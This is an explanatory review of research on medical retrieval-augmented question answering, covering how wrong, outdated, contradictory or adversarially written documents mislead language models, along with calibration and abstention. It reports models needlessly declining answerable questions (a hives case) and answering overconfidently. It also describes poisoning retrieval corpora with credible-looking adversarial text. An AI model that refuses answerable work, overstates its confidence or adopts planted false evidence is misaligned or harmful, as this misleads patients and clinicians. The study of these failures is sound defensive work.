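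The example doesn't establish that the passages caused this error. The published excerpts don't mention ribavirin. The first does mention zidovudine, which was also an answer option, so copying would more likely have produced zidovudine. The model may have chosen the best-known antiviral because nothing in the prompt helped. Steering the search away from the likely wrong diagnosis raised accuracy in the study as a whole, but it usually brought in a different set of passages, so the improvement could come from better evidence as much as from the absence of near misses.

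Medical findings are also specific to particular patients and doses. The trial of corbetine in children, for instance, covers the right drug but the wrong patient group for the 70-year-old with kidney disease. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the expert study when it misread a normal prolactin level. No experiment described here has varied only the dose or the patient group in a retrieved passage, so it is unknown how often such mismatches cause errors.

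Medical writing may add to the problem. Case reports name diagnoses that doctors suspected and then ruled out, and research abstracts often say that a treatment "may" work. In the general-knowledge experiments, wrong answers stated in uncertain terms were the most distracting kind of written passage. If medical models respond similarly, a carefully worded abstract could mislead them without claiming that the treatment works.

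## What happens when the retrieved evidence is wrong or contradictory?

A single wrong document can roughly halve a model's accuracy. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) report that six open models answered an average of 82% of yes/no health questions correctly without any documents. With one document that supported the wrong answer, the average fell to 42.5%. Adding a correct document raised it to 71% or 83%, depending on which document came first.

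### When should a model believe the passage?

A model with retrieved text in its prompt has two sources, the passage and what it learned in training. Suppose it learned that patients with severe kidney disease take 10 mg of corbetine, and the passage is a new guideline that lowers the dose to 5 mg. The model should follow the passage. But if it learned the correct dose of 5 mg and the passage recommends 20 mg, it should ignore the passage. In both cases, a confidently worded passage contradicts what the model learned, and the wording may not show which is right.

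Whether a model should follow a retrieved passage that disagrees with its own answer depends on the corpus. If the passage is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, a model that always follows it gets 90 answers right, but if the passage is right in only 10, the model gets only 10 right. A fair test therefore needs cases where the passage is right and cases where it is wrong, because a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score on a test with only false ones.

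*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models of the time on 1,294 questions from six fields, including 249 on drug doses from UpToDate. Each prompt contained a passage with either the right answer or an altered one. For doses, the altered answer was the correct figure multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 10. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

| Model | Passage wrong, model right without it | Passage right, model wrong without it |
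|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. Claude Opus followed incorrect passages about half as often as GPT-4o and used correct ones just as well, so a model can become more resistant to incorrect text without losing the benefit of correct text.

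The practical importance of that resistance depends on how often retrieved passages are wrong. The overall accuracies in ClashEval, 74.3% for Claude Opus and 61.5% for GPT-4o, weight the two columns equally. If the passage were right in nine out of ten disagreements, the same rates would give overall accuracies of about 87% for Claude Opus and 85% for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset has more errors than a real system would encounter.

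The rates in the table combine all six fields, and the published tables give no separate rate for wrong doses. They show that correct text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on dose questions from 57.8% to 86.3%, so the model still got about one in seven wrong with the right dose in the prompt.

Models were more likely to repeat an altered figure if it was close to their own answer. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation; the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the correct text and 45 mg when given an altered version, but answered 20 mg again when the text said 3 mg or 300 mg. This tendency protects more against absurd errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, than against plausible ones that a doctor could also miss.

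Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their original answer. GPT-4 followed the passage less when the prompt let it use its own judgment than when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the text.

When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the prompt, GPT-4o adopted wrong answers 38% of the time instead of 58%. But when the correct text was present, the extra documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy on dose questions from 83% to 72%.

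### How HealthContradict was built

ClashEval's errors are artificial, whereas HealthContradict, the benchmark that Han and colleagues used, consists of real web pages that contradict each other. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built it from material produced for TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs.

Zhang and colleagues took 130 questions about treatments, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, from three TREC tracks on health misinformation. Experts had settled each answer using scientific evidence, and NIST assessors had recorded whether web pages supported or opposed the treatment. Of these questions, 110 had yes/no labels and pages on both sides. The researchers paired supporting pages with opposing ones, using each page only once, and got 920 pairs covering 81 questions.

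A page counts as correct if its conclusion agrees with the scientific evidence, even if its reasoning is poor. For example, the correct page for the coffee question promotes green coffee for weight loss, but the supporting evidence is a meta-analysis of caffeine. Many of the pages are informal consumer articles, and they average 2,347 words. The test is therefore more like using a chatbot that searches the open web than one that searches PubMed.

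The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 73.5% of the time. Each question appears about 11 times on average, with different pages, so the 920 results carry less information than results on 920 different questions would. Statistical tests that treat the results as independent make the findings look more certain than they are.

### Accuracy with correct, wrong and conflicting pages

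Han and colleagues tested five general models and Meditron3-8B, which has extra medical training. The models have 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each had to answer YES or NO, and the researchers read its choice from the probabilities of those two words. All figures are percent correct.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Wrong page | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
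| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 82.8 | 34.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.4 | 90.4 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 71.3 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 92.0 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 94.9 | 41.1 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 95.2 | 56.2 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 94.5 | 36.5 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Average | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

Every model scored higher with the correct page, but the wrong page lowered scores by far more than the correct page raised them. With both pages, the average score was no better than with no page, even when the correct page came first. When the wrong page came first, all six models did worse than without any pages, and four scored below the 73.5% that always answering "no" would get.

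These losses don't prove that the models treated the wrong page as true, because the prompt told them to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeated the page's claim was following that instruction. The result is relevant to the many RAG systems that give a similar instruction, but the experiment can't show how often the models would accept a false page if the prompt allowed them to disagree with it.

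Zhang and colleagues had already tested eight models with the same prompts. GPT-4o scored 77.5% without a page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the wrong one. The wrong page therefore reduced accuracy even in a stronger model, though less than in the smaller ones. When given the wrong page, Llama-3.1-8B missed 58.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without a page, compared with 31.9% for Meditron3-8B.

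Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps models use correct text and resist incorrect text, but their results on resistance are mixed. The medical model Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.5% when given the wrong page, compared with 54.7% for the general model it was built on.

The two studies also report different scores for the same models. Given the wrong page, Meditron3-8B scored 60.8% in the original study by Zhang and colleagues but 42.8% in the later one by Han and colleagues. Given the correct page, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% in the original study, below its no-page score of 77.9%, but 82.8% in the later one. Han and colleagues presented each prompt as a chat message, the format such models are trained on, while Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing so. If this explains the gap, prompt format changed the results about as much as medical training appeared to.

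### Swapping two documents

In Han and colleagues' test, reversing the order of the same two pages changed 18.6% of the answers overall, from 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The advantage was 19.3 points for Phi-4 and 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, though the Qwen3.5-9B advantage could be due to chance.

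Because there are only two possible answers, every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The figures for Phi-4 therefore imply that moving the wrong page to the front changed about 22% of its answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the shares were about 7% and 5%, so its accuracy hardly changed even though one answer in nine depended on the order of the pages.

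In one example, the question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the expected answer was yes. Qwen3-8B answered YES when the correct page came first and NO when the wrong page came first, both times with a probability that rounds to 100%. The pages contradict each other less sharply than those answers suggest. The correct page says exercise raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, while the wrong one says exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol but strengthens the heart. A good written answer could have reconciled them, but the format allowed only yes or no.

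Putting the best evidence first doesn't reliably help, because the effect of order varies by model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did much better with the correct page first (94.5% against 81.1%), but Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with it second, and Meditron3-8B did equally well in either order. In a real system, the correct page also isn't known in advance, so the system can only put the highest-ranked page first.

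### Confidence when the evidence is wrong

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model signals that it is unsure. Han and colleagues took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence, which is always between 50% and 100%. They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

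ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. If a model is 95% confident about a group of answers and gets half of them right, that group's gap is 0.45. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. The third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

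| Average of six models | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct page | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Wrong page | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Both, wrong first | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

When given only the wrong page, the models were right 42.5% of the time but averaged roughly 88% confidence. Their Brier score was 0.474, much worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by assigning 50% confidence to every answer. Their AUROC was close to 0.5, so a rule such as "show only answers above 90% confidence" would not have removed the errors.

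The models' confidence was not a reliable sign that the pages disagreed. Adding the wrong page to a prompt with the correct one lowered average confidence by only 5 to 6 points, and adding the correct page to a prompt with the wrong one changed it by less than one point. Some models were better calibrated than others. When the prompt contained both pages, with the wrong one first, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.022 for Meditron3-8B and 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.260 for Phi-4.

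Han and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict which answers were confidently wrong, using the model's confidence and numerical representations of the question and pages. They scored each answer as 0.5c − 0.5r, where c is the model's confidence and r is the predicted risk, and let the system abstain on the lowest-scoring answers. With only the wrong page, keeping about half of the answers gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 40.4% when they ranked answers by confidence alone. With both pages and the wrong one first, the figures were 88.0% and 77.6%.

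The gain would probably be smaller in real use. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, but a working system doesn't know whether its pages are correct. They also don't say whether they kept all copies of a question together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifiers could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong instead of how to recognize bad evidence.

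The comparison has another weakness at the strictest setting, where the model was supposed to answer 25% of the questions under each method. Many of Qwen3-4B's confidence values were tied, so it still answered 74% to 78% of the questions when they were ranked by confidence, compared with 22% to 26% when they were ranked by the new score. Part of the new score's advantage at this setting may come from the model answering fewer questions.

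### Typing errors and factual errors in the source

In *Robustness of Question Answering Systems in the Biomedical Domain*, Reeves and Dong (2025) introduced typing errors and factual inaccuracies into data for BioASQ questions and PubMed articles. They then compared RAG with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on material for the task.

Whether retrieval or fine-tuning did better depended on the scenario. One practical difference is that a hospital can remove a retrieved article from the corpus if it finds an error in it, whereas an error learned through fine-tuning usually requires more training to correct.

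When Reeves and Dong asked the models to rate their confidence, the models tended to be overconfident, particularly when the retrieved text was inconsistent or wrong. Han and colleagues found the same problem using probabilities, so it doesn't seem to come from one way of measuring confidence. Reeves and Dong chose the errors themselves, so their study can show how a given kind of error affects the models, but not how often it appears in PubMed articles.

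### Documents written to mislead

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, studied deliberately misleading text. They used 49 questions from two TREC tracks, 22 on COVID-19 treatments and 27 on other health topics, along with human-written pages labelled helpful or harmful in NIST-style TREC assessments. They added six sets of adversarial documents that language models wrote to look credible while supporting the wrong answer. Some were reworked versions of existing pages and others were new.

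Six models wrote free-text answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer took the correct position. The table gives the percentage of answers that did for the 27 general questions. The prompts used neutral wording and contained at most one document each.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful, human-written | Most damaging adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
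| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

The human-written pages are the better guide to ordinary searches, and even with these, GPT-5's rate of correct positions fell to 43.4%. The margin of error for that figure is about 7 points, and probably more, because the 175 harmful pages cover only 27 questions. Two of the adversarial sets, which mostly reworded harmful pages, misled the models less often than the human-written pages did, with the models taking the correct position 52% to 63% of the time.

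The models resisted false text about COVID-19 better than false text on other topics. They answered correctly 58% to 80% of the time when given harmful pages written by people, and 15% to 31% of the time when given the most damaging adversarial set. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more heavily against COVID-19 misinformation. That is plausible, but the COVID-19 pages came from news articles and the others from a general web crawl, so the COVID-19 pages may also have been less persuasive.

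Accuracy also depended on how the user phrased the question. Without documents, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88.9% of the general questions when they were phrased neutrally, but only 66.7% when the user assumed the wrong answer. A helpful document raised the 66.7% to 93.0%.

### How far do good documents offset bad ones?

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve a model's robustness, and their results support this when most of the evidence is good. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages followed by two harmful or adversarial ones, it often answered every neutrally phrased question correctly.

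Adding a helpful document only partly offset the harm from a misleading one. With only the most damaging adversarial documents, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time on general questions whose wording favoured the correct answer. Accuracy rose to 39.1% when a helpful document was placed before the adversarial one and 45.0% when it was placed after, but both figures were far below the 92.5% the model achieved without any documents.

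The order of the two documents made little difference, and the small gap favoured putting the helpful one second. This is the opposite of what Han and colleagues found. GPT-4.1 is stronger than the models they tested, but that can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was sensitive to order in Zhang and colleagues' yes/no test. Writing a full answer may give a model more opportunity to compare the documents than choosing a single word does.

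When eight bad passages came before two helpful ones, accuracy depended on the kind of bad passage. On COVID-19 questions that favoured the right answer, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time with one of the reworded sets but only 25% with the most damaging set. On general questions, its accuracy fell to 4% with the most damaging set. The percentages suggest that these tests used only about 16 COVID-19 questions and 23 general ones, so 4% would be a single correct answer. The larger group of passages always came first, so the tests don't separate the effect of how many passages there were from the effect of their order.

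In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages from a mixture of all the documents. More than nine in ten of its choices were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 correctly answered 13% of the general questions in neutral form. A ranking program can therefore favour misleading text. But the team had put six adversarial documents in the collection for every helpful one, so the result is weak evidence of how often a search of PubMed or the web would return such text. The study measures the harm that follows once bad documents have reached the prompt.

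### Guidelines that have gone out of date

Outdated advice causes the same conflict without anyone making a mistake. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals from official sources, 87 of them in medicine and the rest in law, software and online platform policies.

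They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, and measured how many of those answers became wrong when the prompt included the old advice:

Poisoning rate = correct answers overturned / answers correct without retrieval

When the document contained old advice, the error rate on medical questions was 91% for Llama-3.1-70B and 85% for Qwen2.5-72B. But the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In a smaller comparison, a Llama model's error rate was 66% with that instruction and 30% without it, and a Qwen model's was 75% with it and 37% without it. Old advice therefore caused errors even without the instruction, but the instruction roughly doubled the rate.

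GPT-5.5, a much newer model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. This is the best evidence that recent models remain vulnerable, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether that prompt contained the instruction. If it did, the result mainly shows that GPT-5.5 follows instructions.

Models' readiness to follow retrieved text is useful when the text is current. In tests, four open models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time. Models need such documents most for recent changes. Without retrieval, all 12 models tested did well on medical reversals from years ago, but on recent ones GPT-4o was only 76% accurate and Claude Opus 4.5 was 87% accurate. Telling models to distrust every retrieved document would therefore leave some of them relying on outdated advice from their training.

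Each document in this experiment was a single sentence with a year, and some prompts presented the old advice as the "most current" documentation. Real guidelines include reasons and describe the patients they apply to, and a search may also return the newer version. The poisoning rates therefore apply when the model's only evidence is a brief, outdated recommendation.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four models use dates by showing them the same old advice for 50 reversals and changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models should have followed the advice while it was valid and rejected it afterwards, but the date alone changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was in a sentence and in all 50 when it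 was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

Retracted papers are a related problem, because a stored abstract may read the same as it did before the retraction. The results on expiry dates suggest that a clear retraction notice in the prompt could help a large model, but this is an inference, since Ahmed and colleagues built their benchmark from official guidance rather than research papers.

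### Old and new evidence in the same search

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested models in conditions closer to an ordinary literature search. They asked five models six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as what it is for and what side effects it has, and used Australian consumer medicine leaflets as the reference answers. They searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and gave the models the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted one another most, or those that contradicted one another least. Contradictory abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

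It is unclear how much of that effect came from contradiction itself. A language model trained to compare sentences scored the contradictions, and it may have marked two findings as contradictory when they concerned different patients. The ranking for the "most similar" abstracts also gave extra points to newer ones, so that group could differ from the others in publication date as well as agreement.

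A model can still answer incorrectly after retrieving the current guideline. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that retrieval made models more likely to endorse current advice, but its effect on whether they rejected outdated advice varied by model. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on current medical knowledge was 78.1% without search tools and 76.9% with them. In one case, the system found the right guideline but also added web pages to the prompt, and the model answered incorrectly. The researchers attribute the error to the conflicting sources, though a single case can't rule out an ordinary reasoning error.

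## Can a model tell that the retrieved material is bad?

Models can recognize bad retrieved material only to a limited extent. They can usually pick out documents that belong to a different question, but they accept most documents that are on topic but false. When the evidence is missing, they often decline questions they could have answered, and they stop declining once a single document looks relevant. Most of the detailed results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better.

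"Self-awareness" can refer to three abilities. The first is judging a passage, such as recognizing that the advice to give all adults 20 mg of corbetine is wrong. The second is recognizing that the evidence is insufficient, for example when the search returns only the hip-replacement study and the trial in children. The third is having confidence that matches accuracy, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might reject the 20 mg claim but still be far too confident in another wrong dose.

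### Judging a retrieved example

BioRAB tests whether a model can judge the solved examples it retrieves. Li and colleagues gave every example in the corpus a wrong label. The model had to do the task with a retrieved example in its prompt and identify whether that example was "negative information", meaning it would not help produce the right answer.

Li and colleagues then split the inputs by result. If the model's answer was wrong, they treated the example as harmful, and if the answer was right, they treated it as harmless. This gives two rates:

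Harmful examples recognized = wrong answers where the model called the example harmful / all wrong answers

Harmless examples recognized = right answers where the model called the example harmless / all right answers

The paper calls these the true and the fake negative awareness rates. The table gives both as percentages, along with their sum.

| Dataset | Task | Harmful recognized | Harmless recognized | Sum |
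|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | Extracting drug effects and doses | 5.75 | 94.24 | 99.99 |
| GIT | Extracting biomedical relations | 27.73 | 69.75 | 97.48 |
| PHarmKG | Naming the relation between two items | 0.00 | 63.11 | 63.11 |
| Hetionet | Naming the relation between two items | 1.71 | 31.33 | 33.04 |
| Ade-corpus-v2 | Does the sentence report an adverse drug event? | 68.75 | 70.45 | 139.20 |
| SemClass | Does the sentence support a given triple? | 1.49 | 99.35 | 100.84 |
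| SDoH | Classifying social factors in health | 11.18 | 86.22 | 97.40 |
| BioNLI | Is a statement consistent with a text? | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always says "harmless" scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second. A model that says "harmful" h% of the time, whatever the example, scores h and 100 − h. The sum is therefore 100 for any model that can't tell the examples apart, and it exceeds 100 only if the model says "harmful" more often when its answer is wrong.

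On ADE the sum is almost exactly 100, so the rate of 94.24% is no sign of skill. A model that nearly always said "harmless" would get the same result. The clearest case is SemClass, where the model got 466 of the 600 test items right and 134 wrong with the mislabelled corpus. The rates correspond to correct judgements of harm for 2 of the 134 wrong answers and 463 of the 466 right ones, so the model called almost every example harmless.

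The ADE figures are less certain because both rates may describe the same group of answers. On GIT, the model got 119 of 465 items wrong, and the two rates equal 33/119 and 83/119. No whole number of the 346 right answers gives 69.75%. If both rates come from the wrong answers, they add up to nearly 100% automatically and do not measure discrimination. The 2024 preprint by Li and colleagues gives the same formula for both rates, which fits this explanation. It also gives the ADE rates as 1.07 and 9.15, and the published paper still gives 1.07 in its text but 5.75 in its table.

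Ade-corpus-v2 is the only dataset where the rates suggest the model has some ability to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. The model answered 484 of 500 items correctly, so the first rate is based on only 16 wrong answers. The model gave the verdict "harmful" for 11 of them, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%. The verdicts would also make a poor filter. A system that kept only the examples the model called harmless would keep 341 of the 484 harmless ones and discard the other 143 to catch 11 harmful ones.

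A sum far below 100 means either that the verdicts were systematically backwards or that many replies contained no usable verdict. Missing verdicts seem more likely on BioNLI, where both rates are close to zero. The preprint reports similarly low rates for MedMCQA, 0.26 and 3.92. The SDoH figures have a different problem, because the paper reports a score of 0 on that dataset when all the labels are wrong, which would leave no right answers from which to calculate the second rate.

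### A reversed instruction

The prompt that Li and colleagues quote contradicts their scoring. It reads, "If it is negative, please output False", but the scoring treats "True" as the verdict that an example is harmful. This may be a misprint, although the preprint has the same wording. If the team used the quoted prompt with the scoring they describe, their scoring reversed the verdicts of every model that followed the instruction.

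Reversing the verdicts would change each rate r to 100 − r, as long as every reply contained a verdict. The SemClass rates would become 98.51 and 0.65, which would mean the model called nearly every example harmful. It still couldn't tell which examples would spoil its answer, but it would have detected that the labels were wrong. On Ade-corpus-v2, the rates would become 31.25 and 29.55. Their sum, 60.8, is below 100, so the model would no longer appear skilled and would instead tend to say "harmful" more often when its answer was right than when it was wrong.

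A model could be behaving sensibly when it calls a retrieved example harmful but still answers correctly. Suppose the example is a sentence about a patient who became dizzy on a drug, wrongly labelled as not reporting an adverse event. A model that spots the mistake, ignores the label and correctly classifies the sentence it was given has done what a user would want. If it also calls the example harmful, BioRAB counts that judgement as an error because the model's answer was right.

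The test has the opposite weakness for wrong answers, because a model might have made the same mistake without the example. Accuracy on Ade-corpus-v2 was 96.4% without retrieval and 96.8% with the mislabelled corpus, so the examples can't have caused many of the 16 errors. A better test would score the verdict against the label and measure the effect on the answer separately. It would also need stronger models. BioRAB used the best-scoring combination of model and retriever for each dataset, and on SemClass and Ade-corpus-v2 the model was LLaMA2-13B, from 2023. Li and colleagues also tried to train a model to be more aware, but the average of the two SDoH rates rose only from 48.70 to 49.56.

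### Spotting irrelevant and false documents

Ngo and colleagues tested similar abilities in question answering with their 2024 benchmark, MedRGB. One part measures whether models notice factual errors. GPT-4o wrote a side question about each retrieved document, then edited the document as little as possible so that it persuasively supported a wrong answer to that question. The models had to say which documents contained errors, answer the side questions and then answer the main question.

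The table shows the percentage of documents the models classified correctly on the BioASQ questions, with five documents per prompt. The last column shows the score a model would get by accepting every document.

| True documents in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 28.8 | 13.6 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 45.2 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 20 |
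| 2 of 5 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 44.6 | 40 |
| 3 of 5 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 60 |
| 4 of 5 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 80 |
| All 5 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 99.5 | 100 |

Llama-3-70B did barely better than the model that accepts everything. GPT-3.5 caught the most false documents but also rejected about 12% of the true ones. Ngo and colleagues describe it as the weakest of the three at answering the main questions.

Some of these errors were probably impossible to detect. If an edit changes a figure that the model never learned and that no other document mentions, nothing in the prompt shows that the figure is wrong. A careful doctor would have to look it up. The low scores therefore reflect gaps in the models' knowledge as well as overreliance on the documents.

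Accepting false documents did much more harm on PubMedQA than on MedQA. When all five documents were false instead of true, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 42.2% on PubMedQA but only from 71.9% to 67.3% on MedQA. The edits targeted the side questions, which may have little to do with the right option in a MedQA exam case.

Models were much better at spotting irrelevant documents. In another part of MedRGB, they had to sort documents into relevant and irrelevant. Given one document from the question's own search and four irrelevant ones, the three models classified 80% to 99.5% of them correctly, depending on the question set. But the irrelevant documents came from searches for other questions, so most were probably about a different subject. The task was harder in CRAB, where researchers had chosen irrelevant references close to the question.

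When all five documents had been retrieved for the question being asked, the models called only 46% to 68% of them relevant. Ngo and colleagues suggest that models judge relevance more strictly when they have no irrelevant documents for comparison. A simpler explanation is that many of the documents the models rejected were in fact irrelevant. The benchmark counts every document the search returned as relevant, but experts in the study by Kim and colleagues judged about 78% of MedCPT's passages irrelevant.

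The scores for prompts with 20 documents are harder to interpret. On MedQA, GPT-4o-mini classified 22.4% of the documents correctly when a fifth of them came from the search, and 12.5% when all of them did. Calling every document relevant would have scored 20% in the first case and 100% in the second, and calling every document irrelevant would have scored 80% and 0%. The model probably didn't list most of the documents as either relevant or irrelevant. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how well it judges relevance.

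### Declining when the evidence is missing

The sufficiency part of MedRGB adds "insufficient information" to the answer options. Under the prompt's instructions, a model given only irrelevant documents should answer from its own knowledge if it is certain and decline if it is unsure. Each cell of the table gives the percentages of questions that GPT-4o-mini declined, got right and got wrong when given five documents.

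| Question set | Right without retrieval | All five irrelevant: declined / right / wrong | One from the search: declined / right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 82.9 | 90.0 / 9.4 / 0.6 | 25.9 / 60.8 / 13.3 |
| PubMedQA | 47.0 | 97.2 / 0.8 / 2.0 | 14.2 / 35.2 / 50.6 |
| MedQA | 79.2 | 31.7 / 54.6 / 13.7 | 10.1 / 68.1 / 21.8 |
| Medical MMLU | 88.3 | 52.4 / 43.5 / 4.1 | 20.6 / 66.5 / 12.9 |

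With only irrelevant documents, the model declined nearly all the research questions but fewer than a third of the MedQA questions. The prompt allows the model to answer from memory, so answering an exam question is not in itself a mistake. The model should be judged on whether it declined the questions it would have got wrong.

On MedQA, the model did not recognize when the retrieved material was bad. It answered 68.3% of the questions and got 54.6% of all questions right, so 79.9% of its answers were correct, compared with 79.2% when it had to answer every question without retrieval. It lost about three and a half right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is roughly the ratio expected from declining questions at random. It was somewhat more selective on medical MMLU, where 91.4% of its answers were correct, compared with 88.3% without retrieval.

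Ngo and colleagues give an example of a needless refusal. A 22-year-old woman has hives for the first time, and her examination is normal. Without documents, the model correctly chose to treat the symptoms. Given five irrelevant documents, it noted that none of them applied and declined to answer.

Including one document from the search made the model answer much more often, and on PubMedQA this did more harm than good. Wrong answers rose from 2.0% to 50.6% of the questions. The model got 41% of the questions it answered right, compared with 47.0% when it had no documents. This condition is the more realistic one, because an ordinary retriever almost always finds something that resembles the question, so a model that declines only when every document is obviously off topic would rarely decline in practice.

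More irrelevant text also made the model less likely to decline. When Ngo and colleagues gave it 20 irrelevant documents instead of five, the share of questions it declined fell from 31.7% to 3.0% on MedQA and from 97.2% to 82.8% on PubMedQA. Only about 10 of the 86 PubMedQA answers were correct. That is about 12%, far below the 33% expected from guessing but close to the 11% of PubMedQA questions whose right answer is "maybe". The model may have been choosing "maybe" as another way of declining. If so, this would support the same explanation for the very low scores in the noisy PubMedQA test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues.

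Accuracy was lower in the sufficiency test than in MedRGB's standard test, even when every document came from the search. With five documents, GPT-3.5 scored 55.3% on MedQA, compared with 63.0% or 68.0% in the standard test, depending on the source of the documents. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that models in the standard test answer without being confident. Refusals are too few to explain the drop, as GPT-3.5 declined only 2.3% of the questions. Having to sort the documents first may have made the answers worse.

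In MedRGB's integration test, the model answers a side question about each useful document before the main question. With one useful document out of five, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60.8% to 73.0% on BioASQ and from 66.5% to 80.5% on medical MMLU. The side questions may have directed the model to the right document, but some of the improvement may also come from making it answer. The prompt for this test, as shortened in the paper, doesn't offer the option to decline, and in the sufficiency test the model had declined 26% of the BioASQ questions and 21% of the MMLU questions.

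### Newer tests of abstention

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Twin Worlds* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, cites evidence that even large models often fail to abstain when they should. It also points out that most methods treat abstention separately from how the supplied evidence affects the answer.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested the Qwen3 family on medical questions but did not study retrieval. Giving Qwen3-14B an option to abstain lowered its accuracy from 47.8% to 37.2%, and it abstained on 22.2% of the questions. If the accuracy figure counts abstentions as wrong answers, the model got 47.9% of the remaining questions right, so once again it was no better on the questions it chose to answer than on the full set. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the abstention rate to 1.3%. Altering the questions raised the rate from 22.2% to 27.9%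 without solved examples and from 1.3% to 9.8% with them, so the model did respond to some extent to harder questions.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that splits a question or claim into minimal conditions, checks each one against the evidence, and answers only if the evidence is sufficient. For the corbetine question, the conditions might be the drug, the patient's age, the kidney disease and the daily dose. The trial in children would match the drug but fail on age and kidney disease, even though a search engine would rank it highly.

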